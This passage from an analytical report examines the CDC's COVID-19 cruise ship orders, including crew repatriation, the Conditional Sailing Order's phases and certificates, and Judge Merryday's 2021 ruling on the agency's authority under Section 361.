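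The rule on private transport was meant to keep infected crew members off ordinary flights, but it made charter flights necessary, and the journey home became slow and expensive. By 10 July about 8,825 people had gone home through the attestation process, 314 of them US citizens or residents. More than 14,000 were still on board. The CDC blamed the delays on the shortage of charter flights, the cost to companies and some countries' refusal to let their own citizens return.

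These figures do not account for most of the crew members. If there were 80,000 to 93,000 in April, some 57,000 to 70,000 had left US waters by July in some other way. Most of them probably left on their own ships, since the number of ships in US waters fell steeply. The CDC's counts do not show what happened to them afterwards.

A company could use commercial flights for a ship again once the ship reached "Green" status under the CDC's colour code. A ship was Green if it had gone 28 days without a confirmed case or a COVID-like illness among its crew, and had taken on new crew only under strict conditions. If someone on a Green ship fell ill, the ship became "Yellow" and could no longer use commercial flights. If a test did not rule out COVID-19 within a week, the ship became "Red", and the crew had to stay in their cabins as much as possible outside working hours.

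The code rewarded ships that kept the virus out, but it also gave crew members a reason to hide symptoms, since reporting them could delay everyone's journey home. The CDC did not mention this incentive, though in September it listed crew members' failure to report symptoms among the obstacles to controlling the disease.

### Breaches and withdrawals

The CDC suspected several companies of breaking the rules and wrote to them. Its July account of these exchanges mentions no fines or prosecutions.

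The first formal notice went to Holland America on 29 April, after a crew member tried to leave the Oosterdam in Los Angeles without an attestation. Six federal, state and local agencies, including the police, had become involved. The company blamed confusion between the ship's staff and its local port agents.

Royal Caribbean's case was more serious. On 13 May the company told the CDC that it believed it was in full compliance. Between 12 and 20 May it made 64 crew transfers among 21 ships and submitted the attestations only afterwards. It first described the transferred crew as having recovered from COVID-19, but later acknowledged that they did not meet the CDC's criteria for recovery. It attributed the error to misreading the guidance.

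Norwegian received two notices over reports of shared cabins, self-service buffets and crew members without masks. It first replied that it was encouraging masks and that up to four people could share a table. After the second notice, it required masks, used "mask patrols" to enforce the rule, ended self-service meals and confirmed that every remaining crew member had a single cabin.

Disney had to explain why rooms for sick and healthy crew were mixed on the Disney Wonder, where 229 people had confirmed infections. It said it had too few empty cabins with balconies and that moving people was difficult. Between mid-July and late September, the CDC checked 11 ships and found that their operators were following the rules. Letters seem to have been enough to get companies to comply, at least those that hoped to carry passengers from US ports again.

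Other companies took their ships elsewhere. Carnival told the CDC on 24 May and 3 June that it had no ships left in US waters and did not expect any to return while the order lasted. The CDC then stopped reviewing Carnival's plan. Windstar and Virgin Voyages also withdrew. Of the 108 ships in US waters in mid-April, 31 remained on 28 September.

The ships' withdrawal relieved American hospitals and ports, which was one of the CDC's aims. It also put the ships and their crews outside the agency's authority, because the order applied to a foreign ship only if it was in US waters or planned to return. In July the CDC dealt with part of this problem by requiring 28 days of illness reports from a ship before it could return, and a complete response plan from its operator. These requirements did not affect a company that kept its ships away until the order expired.

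### Illness and death among the crews

Between mid-April and late September, ships in US jurisdiction reported 6,088 virus tests on crew members, of which 294 (5%) were positive. Twenty-four crew members were hospitalized, 15 needed medical evacuation and two needed a ventilator. The 5% is a share of tests, although Maloney wrote that five percent of crew members had tested positive. Some crew members may have had several tests and others none, so the figure does not show how many caught the virus.

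The CDC never published a separate count of crew deaths. It had counted 41 deaths among passengers and crew by 28 September, up from 34 on 10 July. Large ships in US waters carried no cruise passengers between those dates, so the seven additional deaths must have been crew members or late reports of earlier deaths. A Miami Herald investigation linked 110 deaths to 86 ocean-going ships, according to Anchorage Daily News' *White House blocks CDC order to keep cruise ships docked until February* (2020). The Herald's total is probably higher because it also included ships outside US jurisdiction.

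The CDC described the death of a crew member who had tested negative in his home country, flown to the United States to join his ship and gone straight into quarantine in a private cabin. About nine hours later, colleagues making a routine temperature check found him dead. A test after his death was positive. He had reported no symptoms when he was screened, but his family told the company that he had had a dry cough and an itchy throat before he travelled. Another crew member on the same ship had also tested negative at home and then positive in quarantine. Tests of all 174 people on board found no other cases, which suggests that quarantine had kept the virus from spreading.

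The CDC's orders contain no figures on the crews' mental health. The weekly form that companies had to fill in tracked respiratory disease and was not designed to detect depression or suicide. The rules do show how crew members had to live for months. They could not go ashore without permission. On a ship that was not Green, the bars and gyms were closed, social gatherings were forbidden, and people had to spend most of their free time alone in a cabin. One new case could prolong these conditions by at least 28 days.

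## The Conditional Sailing Order: reopening by permit

The No Sail Order expired on 31 October 2020, but large cruise ships still could not carry passengers in US waters. The Conditional Sailing Order, which the CDC had issued the day before, kept the prohibition but allowed a ship to carry passengers again once the CDC had certified it. To get the certificate, the ship's operator had to show that it could detect COVID-19 on board and care for the sick. The first ship sailed with paying passengers nearly eight months later, and for five of those months operators had no instructions for the order's second phase.

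### Why the CDC chose a permit

In the order, the CDC considered two alternatives to permits. It could have let cruises resume with no public health oversight, but it expected the virus to spread from one voyage to the next and on to other states. It could also have kept extending the No Sail Order, but that would have treated careful and careless operators alike. Under a permit system, lines that took good precautions could return sooner, while the others stayed in port. The CDC did not discuss the middle course of issuing recommendations, as it had for hotels and airlines.

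The agency also gave an economic reason for oversight, writing that it would correct "a market failure stemming from information asymmetry". Passengers cannot tell which of a line's precautions work. On this reasoning, a line that spends heavily on testing may gain no customers from a rival that does not, so the government has to set minimum precautions for every line.

This argument alone does not justify a permit system, because the CDC could have supplied the missing information by publishing a safety rating for each ship, much as it already published colour codes. The better reason for a permit is the risk to people who never chose to cruise, such as the relatives and hospital staff whom passengers meet when they get home. A rating would not protect them, and the CDC cited the risk to them as a reason against unrestricted sailing.

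Part of the order's design came from the Healthy Sail Panel, which Royal Caribbean and Norwegian had set up in July 2020. Its chairmen were Michael Leavitt, a former health secretary, and Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration. Its working groups covered screening, the ship's environment, the response to outbreaks, and the choice of destinations. The CDC sent two observers. Misrahi reports that the agency took the phased return and the simulated voyage from the panel's recommendations, but wanted stricter measures to keep infected people from boarding. The judge in Florida's case later called the simulated voyage "costly and burdensome".

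The CDC also drew on the nearly 13,000 comments it had received over the summer. About 75% of respondents supported a return to cruising, though most of these wanted more precautions first. The rest favoured delay, many of them until a vaccine was widely available. About 74% of all respondents supported testing everyone before boarding, 85% masks for passengers, and 90% carrying fewer people. The respondents chose to write in and included cruise companies, ports and travel businesses, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they suggest that many people who wanted to cruise would accept the restrictions.

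### The four phases

Phase 1 protected the crew. Within 60 days, an operator had to send samples from every crew member on board to a laboratory on shore and buy a rapid testing machine for the ship. After that, it had to test the whole crew every week. New crew members had to take a test on the day they joined and spend 14 days in quarantine on board. The operator also had to keep following its response plan from the No Sail Order.

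The testing machine caused some confusion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2021), operators had to "build a laboratory aboard each vessel". Treffiletti (2021), in *Third Declaration of Captain Aimee Trefiletti*, a sworn statement by the head of the CDC's Maritime Unit, described a device the size of a desktop printer that fit in the ship's existing medical centre. The CDC may have contributed to the confusion, because its summary of the Conditional Sailing Order referred to operators building "laboratory capacity".

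Phase 2 had two parts, which is why the judge counted at least five phases in all. In Phase 2A, the operator needed written approval from the port and the local health authorities everywhere in the United States that the ship would dock. The approval had to include three agreements:

- a medical agreement with hospitals or other providers on shore that would take patients from the ship
- a housing agreement for places on shore where infected people could isolate and their contacts could quarantine
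- a port agreement that determined how many cruise ships could use the port, so that an outbreak would not overwhelm local services

These agreements dealt with the shortage of beds and housing that the Grand Princess had exposed. They also gave local authorities a veto, since a ship could not call at a port that refused to sign.

In Phase 2B, the operator had to run at least one simulated voyage with volunteer passengers. The volunteers had to be adults with a written statement from a health provider that no medical condition put them at high risk. The operator could not pay or reward them, or make the trip a condition of employment. It had to warn them in writing that they were testing "unproven and untested" safety protocols. During the voyage, the crew had to rehearse check-in, meals, entertainment, evacuation, the transfer of sick people to isolation rooms, and the quarantine of everyone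 else. The operator had to test everyone on board for COVID-19 at the start and end of the trip, then send the CDC an "after-action" report on what had gone wrong and how it would fix those problems. The CDC could ask for changes or for another voyage.

In Phase 3, the operator had to apply for a Conditional Sailing Certificate at least 60 days before it planned to sail. The chief executive, chief compliance officer and most senior medical officer had to sign for the cruise line and all its parent companies. They had to attest that the ship met the CDC's standards and could manage severe cases and outbreaks, and a false statement was a federal crime.

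Phase 4 allowed passenger voyages of up to seven days. The operator had to test everyone on the days they boarded and left the ship. If the number of cases on board reached a threshold that the CDC would set, the operator had to end the voyage at once, return to the US port of departure and cancel later voyages until the CDC allowed them. It had to warn customers of this before they booked.

The CDC kept broad control. It could add requirements by posting technical instructions on its website, and it could limit a certified ship's passenger numbers, route or activities. It could suspend or revoke the certificate if the operator broke the rules, or for public health reasons "affecting cruise travel as a whole", so even an operator that had followed every rule could lose its certificate. An operator had 30 days to appeal to the CDC director. Appeals covered decisions based on factors particular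 to that operator, which suggests that no operator could have appealed a suspension of the whole industry.

### Five months without instructions

Operators were supposed to finish the first round of crew tests by 29 December 2020. The change log in CDC's *Technical Instructions for Mitigation of COVID-19 Among Cruise Ship Crew* (2020) records only small updates that month, such as a wider choice of laboratory tests. The CDC did not explain how to complete the port agreements until 2 April 2021, five months after it had issued the order. (Misrahi's article misprints the year as 2022 in one place.)

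Misrahi reports three explanations from the CDC. Operators needed more time to test their crews and buy equipment, some of which was scarce. CDC staff had to brief the new leaders who arrived with the change of administration in January. The agency also had to consult federal and local partners to draft the instructions.

The equipment shortage was probably a real obstacle. According to *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the government's reply to Florida, 56 of the 59 ships then in US waters had tested their whole crews by 26 April, but only 47 had completed Phase 1. The shortage explains why some ships were late, but not why the ships that were ready could not move on. The other two explanations, both about delays within government, account for that better. The CDC had preferred a permit system because careful lines could advance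 faster than others. But until April every line had to wait at the same point, so the permit system worked much like the ban.

The April instructions also added duties for operators, who had to report cases daily instead of weekly and test crews based on each ship's colour code, according to the announcement in Cruise Business' *CDC Issues Next Phase of the Conditional Sail Order*. They also had to plan the vaccination of crew and port workers, since vaccines had become available after the CDC wrote the order.

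CLIA responded on 5 April that the instructions were "largely unworkable" and seemed to reflect a "zero-risk objective", while the rest of the economy was only expected to reduce risk. Some companies threatened to move their ships out of the United States. CLIA overstated the order's aim, since the CDC had consistently written about mitigating risk, and its threshold for ending voyages implied that some cases were tolerable. CLIA had a stronger case on workability. Later that month, the CDC conceded that hospitals could not guarantee a specific number of beds for cruise passengers and relaxed several other requirements.

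### The vaccination shortcut

On 12 April the CDC and other federal agencies began meeting cruise companies twice a week. On 28 April the CDC sent the companies a letter in which it acknowledged that cruising would never be a "zero-risk" activity and committed itself to passenger voyages by mid-summer. It also made the process easier:

- The CDC would answer applications for certificates within five business days.
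- One agreement could cover several ports.
- Operators could bring up to half of the non-essential crew for their first passenger voyages on board before the port agreements were final.
- In planning quarantine housing, operators could take into account passengers who were able to drive home and quarantine there.
- A ship could skip the simulated voyage if 98% of its crew and 95% of its passengers were fully vaccinated.

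The vaccination shortcut mattered most. The CDC based the percentages on modelling, which indicated that ships needed high vaccination rates, along with testing and quarantine, to avoid large outbreaks. By early July it had lowered the figure for crews to 95%. A ship with 2,000 passengers could carry no more than 100 who were not fully vaccinated, including children too young for any vaccine. This made the shortcut harder to use for lines that depend on families. Both Disney ships with CDC approvals in early July were preparing for simulated voyages. Florida's new law against demanding proof of vaccination was a further obstacle.

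On 5 May the CDC published its instructions for simulated voyages and an operations manual, announcing them in *Conditional Sailing Order Technical Instructions and Operations Manual* (2021). Operators now had everything they needed to apply for a certificate. One cruise executive still doubted that ships could sail from the United States that summer, but the first ship left seven weeks later.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that the CDC's reply to Florida's motion was due on the day the instructions came out. Florida had sued on 8 April, four days before the twice-weekly meetings began, and the timing suggests that the lawsuit pressured the agency. But vaccination rates were also rising and the industry was pressing for changes, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration was due to the lawsuit.

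The CDC revised its instructions four more times by 4 June, saying the changes reduced the burden on cruise lines as the pandemic eased. The judge was more concerned that the agency could change the requirements whenever it wished. The revisions did make it easier to sail, but cruise lines hire crews and sell tickets months ahead, so they also need to know which rules will apply when the ship leaves.

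### Freedom of the Seas and Celebrity Edge

The Royal Caribbean Group's Freedom of the Seas took the simulated-voyage route to a certificate, leaving Miami with volunteers on 20 June 2021. Five CDC inspectors examined the ship, and three of them stayed on board until it returned on 22 June.

Treffiletti reports that the inspectors found serious faults. Some staff did not know how to use the testing equipment properly, or failed to identify unvaccinated passengers who had to wear masks. The written testing procedures were incomplete. People waiting for a test mixed with other passengers, and those who tested positive were not kept away from those cleared to board. The company discussed the faults with the inspectors and submitted its after-action report. The CDC issued the certificate on 28 June, and the ship sailed with paying passengers on 2 July, only 12 days after the trial began.

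Celebrity Edge used the vaccination shortcut. It had provisional approval by 4 June and left Port Everglades, near Fort Lauderdale, on 26 June, on the first cruise with paying passengers from a US port since March 2020. Four CDC inspectors came aboard but did not sail with the ship. At check-in, they saw unvaccinated passengers mixing with others while still waiting for their test results, and staff who were unsure where to send them. The CDC told the company to correct this, but was less concerned because 95% of the passengers and crew were vaccinated.

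The inspectors found similar problems during boarding on both ships. On Freedom of the Seas, they found them on the simulated voyage, before any customers were on board. On Celebrity Edge, the first paying passengers were already checking in, and the CDC relied on vaccination to limit the harm. The trial was therefore a useful rehearsal but a less demanding test than the order implied, because the CDC accepted a written report on the faults and did not require a second voyage.

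Treffiletti also wrote that operators had recorded positive test results as negative, repeated tests to avoid reporting a positive one, and mistakenly let crew members out of quarantine early. She was arguing for the order to stay in force in Florida, and she did not say how often this had happened or on which ships. These are still good reasons for outside checks, because an operator that reports its own cases can hide them.

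### How many ships completed the process

The table's June figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the July figures from Treffiletti, and the October figures from CDC's *Temporary Extension and Modification of Framework for Conditional Sailing Order* (2021).

| | 4 June 2021 | 5 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships covered by the order | 59 | 65 | 83 |
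| Ships with approved port agreements | 22 | 47 | 83 |
| Simulated voyages approved | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Ships with certificates | 2 (provisional) | 12 | 53 |

The order applied to any large cruise ship that operated in US waters or planned to return to them while the order was in force, so the number of ships covered rose as companies brought back ships they had kept abroad. The Silver Muse, for example, became the 65th ship when it entered US waters on 4 July. The October total also includes ships sailing from Florida, where the order had been voluntary since the injunction took effect in July.

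The group of ships kept changing, so the figures do not follow a single fleet. In April, 56 ships had tested their whole crews, but in July only 53 had. Some of the ships tested earlier had presumably left US waters, while new arrivals had not finished testing.

Most ships qualified by having highly vaccinated passengers and crews, not by completing a simulated voyage, the main safety test the CDC had designed in 2020. By 5 July only Freedom of the Seas had completed a simulated voyage, so the other 11 certificates must have gone to ships that qualified through vaccination. By October the CDC had issued 53 certificates but approved only 18 simulated voyages, so at least 35 ships had qualified without one.

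The simulated-voyage route was also more prone to delay. In June, three ships postponed their trial voyages after crew members tested positive. A fourth ship, using the vaccination shortcut, had one case among its crew, and the CDC cleared it to sail after an investigation.

### The extension and the voluntary programme

The order was due to expire on 1 November 2021. On 25 October the CDC extended it to 15 January 2022, mainly because of the more contagious Delta variant and infections among vaccinated people. Ships following the order had reported 1,359 confirmed cases since cruises resumed in June. One ship had 112 cases over four consecutive voyages, although everyone on board was vaccinated. The CDC credited high vaccination rates with keeping the ships' medical centres from being overwhelmed.

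The extension covered only foreign-registered ships. The CDC reasoned that ships sailing solely between US ports could reach a hospital more quickly and that the Food and Drug Administration already supervised them. This released one operator, the American Queen Steamboat Company, and the Pride of America, a Norwegian Cruise Line ship that sails around Hawaii. The order also applied only where state and local authorities had no disease-control programme for foreign ships. The CDC knew of no state or territory with a programme that would replace the order, so this limit had no practical effect.

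The CDC also dropped several of the original rules. Voyages could last longer than seven days, and applicants no longer had to make a statement under threat of criminal penalties. An outbreak could still end a voyage, but no longer did so automatically. Ships that already carried highly vaccinated passengers, or that had been sailing abroad, could replace the full simulated voyage with a shorter procedure if they wanted to take more unvaccinated people. Every ship under the order still needed a certificate, which the CDC could still revoke.

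When the order lapsed on 15 January 2022, the CDC could only recommend that operators join its new COVID-19 programme for cruise ships. Compliance with the order had already been voluntary in Florida since July 2021. If an operator there had declined to follow it, the CDC would have listed the ship as "Gray" on its website, meaning that the agency could not confirm that the ship's precautions met CDC standards. No operator in Florida declined, and all the major lines joined the national programme by the February deadline.

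The companies had commercial reasons to take part. Treffiletti recounts that at meetings in 2021 they told the CDC they wanted to win back passengers' confidence and feared that a large outbreak on one ship could jeopardize the whole industry's return. The programme lasted six months, until the CDC ended it on 18 July 2022.

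## Did the quarantine statute allow an industry-wide halt?

On 18 June 2021 Judge Steven Merryday ruled that the CDC had probably exceeded its powers by imposing the Conditional Sailing Order. He did not decide whether the No Sail Order was lawful, because it had expired more than seven months earlier and Florida had not asked him to review it. The headline of The Volokh Conspiracy's *CDC No-Sail Order Likely Exceeds the CDC's Statutory Powers* (2021) uses the earlier order's name for the later one. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the government pointed out that Florida had never challenged the No Sail Order while it was in force. Misrahi mentions no other suit when he summarizes the litigation, so it seems no court ever ruled on the ban itself. Its legality has to be inferred from what Merryday wrote about the Conditional Sailing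 Order's permit system.

Two of Florida's five claims concerned the CDC's authority. Count I was that the order went beyond Section 361 and the regulations under it. Count V was a fallback: if Section 361 did allow such an order, Congress had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to the CDC. The judge found Florida "highly likely" to win on Count I, and likely to win on Count V if he was wrong about Count I. His argument had four parts:

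1. Section 361 lists the kinds of measures the CDC may use, and most of the Conditional Sailing Order does not resemble them.
2. Federal quarantine had always been narrow and brief, and the 1944 Act preserved that practice.
3. The CDC's conditions on free pratique were so heavy that they amounted to detaining a fleet, which its regulations do not allow.
4. Congress has to speak clearly to grant so large a power, and granting it in such vague words would be unconstitutional.

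### The list of measures in Section 361

The dispute began with the first two sentences of Section 361. The first grants a broad power to make regulations, and the second lists measures for carrying them out, from inspection and fumigation to "other measures". The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the second sentence narrows the first, so that officials can decide when to act against a disease but must use measures similar to those on the list.

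The judge supported this reading with several canons, the rules of thumb courts use to interpret statutes:

- *Ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"): a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those on the list, so "other measures" means measures like fumigation or inspection.
- *Noscitur a sociis* ("known by its companions"): an ambiguous word takes its meaning from the words around it.
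- The canon against surplusage: every part of a statute should have some effect. If the CDC could do anything it found necessary, Congress had no reason to write the second sentence.
- Constitutional avoidance: a court should prefer a reading that does not put the statute's validity in doubt.

*Ejusdem generis* and *noscitur a sociis* support nearly the same argument here. The CDC answered the surplusage argument by saying that the statute's list shows how far the power extends, since officials may even destroy private property. A list of examples can show this without excluding measures it doesn't mention.

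Most of the recent cases Judge Merryday relied on concerned another CDC order under Section 361, a nationwide ban on certain evictions during the pandemic. In *Tiger Lily v. HUD* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend a judgment against the ban. It reasoned that entering a property to sanitize it or remove infected matter differs in nature from forbidding evictions. In *Skyworks v. CDC* (2021), a federal court in Ohio held that the CDC may act only on specific infected animals or articles. Merryday thought a third decision against the ban, *Alabama Association of Realtors*, gave the clearest reading of the statute. But federal courts in Georgia and Louisiana had sided with the CDC in 2020, reasoning that Congress had left health officials to judge what was necessary.

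The government replied that the eviction cases did not apply. The Sixth Circuit had relied partly on the states' traditional role in regulating landlords and tenants, whereas ships on international voyages are plainly a federal matter. Judge Merryday acknowledged that none of the eviction cases involved a ship or other carrier. This difference removes the concern about federal intrusion on the states' territory, but it does not affect the argument about the statute's list, because the same words govern evictions and ships.

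The CDC's best textual argument was that the list in Section 361 cannot be complete, because later subsections regulate the detention of people, which is not on it. The judge answered that those subsections restrict quarantine, for example by limiting one kind to people arriving from abroad. But a restriction on detaining people makes sense only if the section allows officials to detain them, so the CDC was right that the list is not exhaustive. This does not establish that the CDC could impose a permit system on an industry, because quarantining an infected person, like fumigating a cargo, targets a particular source of disease.

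The judge was less consistent about whether the CDC must find infection before it acts. He first reasoned from the statute's grammar that the words "found to be so infected" apply only to the destruction of animals and articles, so inspection and disinfection require no such finding. A few pages later he adopted the view in *Skyworks* that Section 361 allows the CDC to regulate only "an infected or infecting item". If his reading of the grammar is right, the CDC may inspect or disinfect a ship that looks healthy, as quarantine officers had always done.

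This also makes the dispute over the word "article" less important. At a hearing, the government argued that a cruise ship is an "article". The judge found this absurd, and noted that the CDC's own regulations distinguish a carrier from an "article or thing on board". His argument was stronger than the government's, but under his own grammatical reading of the statute, the CDC needs a ship to be an "article" only if it wants to destroy the ship.

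A 2010 case about turtles may have helped the CDC more. A federal court in Louisiana upheld the Food and Drug Administration's ban on selling turtles with shells less than four inches long, which was imposed under the same statute to prevent disease. The judge in the cruise case wrote that the government had offered this precedent "perhaps in jest". Yet it is a real precedent for acting against a whole category, because the ban applied whether or not a particular turtle was infected. It gives only weak support for halting cruises, since live animals that carry disease are much closer to the statute's list than a shipping business is.

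The judge also considered the neighbouring provisions of the Act, which allow the government to run quarantine stations, require a "bill of health" describing a ship's sanitary history, and prohibit people and goods from entering from abroad under regulations the president approves. He concluded that together they describe a system of inspecting and briefly holding arrivals. One could also argue from the power to prohibit entry, though the judge did not, that Congress knew how to authorize a ban and did so in a separate provision.

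### Federal quarantine before 2020

The government told the court that federal action against disease went back to 1796. Judge Merryday replied that the 1796 law only let the president direct federal officers to help enforce the states' quarantines. The states held most of the power over quarantine for about a century. In 1878, after outbreaks of yellow fever and cholera, Congress first authorized federal quarantine measures separate from those of the states, but still forbade interference with state quarantine laws.

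A ship arriving in that period anchored at a quarantine station outside the port. Officers came aboard, checked where it had been and looked for disease. If they found none, they granted pratique, or permission to enter the port. If they had doubts, they could hold the ship, but usually only for the incubation period of the disease, typically five to twenty days. John Woodworth, the surgeon general who did most to build up the federal role, thought it unjustifiable to hold a ship any longer.

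The government then needed these controls less and less. From 1937 a ship could get pratique, or permission to enter port, by radio if its operator declared it healthy. The CDC had 55 quarantine stations in 1967, when it took over part of the quarantine power, and seven by 1995. It increased the number to 20 after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

The CDC itself said that the 1944 Act "consolidates and codifies" existing federal powers, so the judge concluded that the Act's authority should be no wider than the practice of the time. He also concluded that no federal agency had ever held a ship for more than fifteen months or detained a whole industry's fleet. He wrote that a court should be sceptical when an agency discovers such a power in a statute more than 75 years old.

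The judge's history of quarantines contains a partial counterexample. During the cholera scare of 1892, federal officials declared a 20-day quarantine of all ships carrying immigrants from any foreign port and temporarily barred ships from infected districts if they lacked a certificate of disinfection. These measures applied to classes of ships, without a finding about any particular ship. The judge called them among the more "extreme" of the era and noted that officials had declared the 20-day quarantine under state laws. The record therefore supports him more strongly on how long federal quarantines lasted than on how many ships they could cover.

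Arguments from past practice are also limited because an emergency power may go unused for decades if no emergency calls for it. The government argued that Congress chose broad words because it remembered the death toll of epidemics like yellow fever. The 1944 Act also went beyond earlier law by adding the power to destroy infected animals and articles and by extending quarantine to aircraft. The history makes the CDC's reading look surprising, but it cannot settle what "other measures" means.

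### Free pratique or detention

The CDC defended the order mainly as a condition on free pratique, the permission a ship needs to enter port. In the government's view, nothing in the statute stopped the agency from withholding that permission from many ships for a long time.

The judge rejected this based on the wording of 42 CFR 71.31(b). The regulation ties detention to the "measures outlined in this part", meaning Part 71. He read detention and controlled free pratique as temporary means of carrying out those measures. If the CDC wants a ship's cargo disinfected or its vermin killed, it can hold the ship until that is done. Part 71 does not mention simulated voyages or agreements with ports and hospitals. The regulation also refers first to "a carrier" and then to "the carrier", which suggested to him that it deals with one ship at a time.

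The government replied that the regulation sets no time limit on detention and that the neighbouring rule, 42 CFR 71.32(b), allows "other related measures" that the CDC considers necessary. The judge read "related" as another sign that such measures must resemble disinfection and fumigation.

The judge also objected that both regulations apply only to an "arriving carrier", while the order restricted ships that he described as moored in US ports for over fifteen months. The CDC answered that those ships would arrive again after their next voyage. The judge called this circular, because the order itself kept them from making that voyage with passengers. The CDC also argued that 42 CFR 70.2, which covers the interstate spread of disease, would fill any gap. He replied that this rule gives the CDC no more power than the statute and also requires a finding that the states' measures are insufficient.

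Most of the ships in US waters in April 2020 had left by that September, so the judge was wrong to describe the fleet as stuck in port. In a declaration for the CDC's appeal, Aimee Treffiletti, the head of its Maritime Unit, stated that the agency had never detained a ship under the order and that operators who rejected the conditions could leave. Misrahi argues that the judge wrongly equated conditions on pratique with detention. The regulations define detention as the "temporary holding" of a ship, which does not cover a ship that is free to sail to the Bahamas.

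But this does not show that the CDC had the authority it needed. Being free to leave empty is of little use to a company that makes its money carrying passengers from Miami. Even if the order only set conditions on pratique, the CDC still had to show that Part 71 allowed those conditions. The judge's argument on that point does not depend on the word "detention".

### The disputed facts

The CDC also disputed the judge's description of the order's requirements in Treffiletti's July 2021 declaration, which came after the ruling. The table compares the judge's account with the CDC's, as Misrahi reports it.

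| | The judge's description | The CDC's description |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Operators had to build a laboratory on each ship | Operators had to buy a testing device the size of a desktop printer |
| Ventilation | Operators had to "revamp" the ship's ventilation system | Existing systems, such as toilet exhaust fans, had to work properly; medical centres and isolation cabins needed air to flow in and not out |
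| Freedom to move | Ships had to "remain detained" until they met changing requirements | Ships could leave US waters, or move about within them if they followed the order |

The CDC seems to have been right about the testing device, judging by the order's Phase 1 requirements. The difference on ventilation is partly one of degree, since creating negative pressure in a cabin can require some engineering. The judge also listed the vaccination shortcut among the unauthorized requirements, although it was optional.

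These corrections matter to the judge's legal argument because he was asking whether the order resembled inspection and sanitation, and testing the crew with a small machine and checking exhaust fans resemble them quite closely. The government had argued in its brief that the order was "not different in kind" from the measures on the list, and it had a good case on those two requirements. Its case is weaker for the simulated voyages, the port agreements and the certificate that the CDC could revoke for an entire industry. The judge could still have reached the same result even if he had accepted every correction.

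### Clear authorization and the limits of delegation

The judge next turned to the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to grant a power this large in clear words. He relied on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco without clear authority. He saw the same features in the cruise case: an industry worth billions, an old statute and an unprecedented claim of power.

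He also noted that the CDC had accepted that its order, if it was a rule at all, was a "major rule", a category that includes rules with an economic effect above $100 million. The government had a good answer. The statute that defines major rules gives Congress a chance to reject the ones agencies issue, so a rule is not beyond an agency's power simply because it is major. The comparison with tobacco was stronger because it rested on the novelty of the claimed power as well as the amount of money at stake.

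The government's lawyers helped the judge's case with their answers at the hearings. He asked them several times what the CDC could not do under Section 361. They replied that the agency had to find a risk that disease would spread between states or from abroad, and that its measures had to be necessary to control it. Both conditions limit when the CDC may act but leave open what it may do. When he pressed them further, they said the CDC could shut down the airlines, and even transportation in general, subject to review for arbitrariness. At the second hearing, on 10 June, a government lawyer said that the agency's legal authority went "all the way to getting transmission to zero". The CDC counted even one person infecting another as transmission.

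The judge called this claim "acutely and singularly authoritarian". He wondered whether the CDC director could ban sex to stop the spread of syphilis. He also imagined a tax code under which the revenue service would collect tax at whatever rate it found fair and necessary. In both examples, officials have a purpose but no limits on how they pursue it.

This led Judge Merryday to Florida's fallback claim, which rested on the nondelegation doctrine. Under that doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1928. He ruled that Section 361, as the CDC read it, failed that test. He also proposed asking whether one can tell, when Congress passes a statute, which activities the agency may regulate, for how long and by what means, and whether any activity clearly lies outside the agency's power.

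The nondelegation argument was the weakest part of the ruling under the law as it stood in 2021. The Supreme Court had struck down federal statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935. In 1943 it upheld a law that told the Federal Communications Commission to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a standard at least as vague as preventing the spread of disease. The federal court in Louisiana that upheld the eviction ban had found Section 361 specific enough. On appeal, the CDC added that the doctrine has less force in foreign affairs, and that the cruise ships in Florida were foreign vessels on foreign itineraries.

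The judge knew that the precedents were against him. He counted five Supreme Court justices who had shown dissatisfaction with the existing test and predicted that the Court would soon adopt a stricter one, but a trial judge has to apply the test that exists. He used the doctrine more persuasively to support the narrow reading of the statute, because a court has a reason to prefer that reading if the broad one raises a serious constitutional doubt.

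The government could have reduced that doubt by claiming a narrower power. At the end of its brief, it argued that Congress had clearly authorized "at least" direct health regulation of ships and other transport between states and countries. That power would cover cruise ships but not landlords, churches or most other businesses. At the hearings, however, the government's lawyers defended a power over the whole economy, which invited the judge to rule on that broader claim.

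### Did Congress approve the order in the Alaska Tourism Restoration Act?

While the judge was considering the case, Congress passed the waiver for the Alaska route, which covered only ships that held a Conditional Sailing Certificate and complied with it. The CDC argued that Congress had ratified the permit system by passing the waiver. Congress can ratify an agency action that it could have authorized beforehand, which makes the action lawful even if the agency had no power to take it.

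The judge accepted the principle but found no ratification. He wrote that Congress must ratify clearly, and that in this law it had used the certificate merely as a convenient way to identify which ships would benefit. The Act was about three pages long, was meant to let ships sail, and contained little to suggest that Congress had considered the CDC's reading of Section 361. He added that Congress could not ratify a reading that violated the Constitution.

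Misrahi, the HHS lawyer, calls this reasoning "puzzling". He points out that the Act also lists the eligible ships by name, so Congress did not need to identify them by their certificates. In his view, Congress must have mentioned the certificate to approve it. He accuses the judge of ignoring the canon against surplusage, which the judge had used against the CDC.

Misrahi is right that the certificate was not needed to identify the exempt ships, but a ship that lost its certificate would also lose its exemption, even if the Act named it. The requirement has this effect whether or not Congress meant to endorse the CDC's powers elsewhere. It is therefore good evidence that Congress wanted certified ships on the Alaska route, but much weaker evidence that it approved the permit system in Florida.

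Another clause in the Act is more directly relevant to the No Sail Order, because under it the exemption would not apply if the CDC issued an order under Section 361 that "requires covered cruise ships to suspend vessel operations". The judge considered this clause too and found that it fell well short of an endorsement. That seems right, since a legislature can plan for an agency's order without deciding that the order is legal. Still, the clause shows that in May 2021 Congress thought the CDC might well suspend cruises again and did not forbid it.

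### Would the same reasoning defeat a short, total ban?

Although the case was about the permit system, the judge treated the No Sail Order and its successor as one continuous closure of fifteen months. Several of his arguments depend on the length of the closure or the detail of the conditions, and would not apply to a ban lasting a few weeks.

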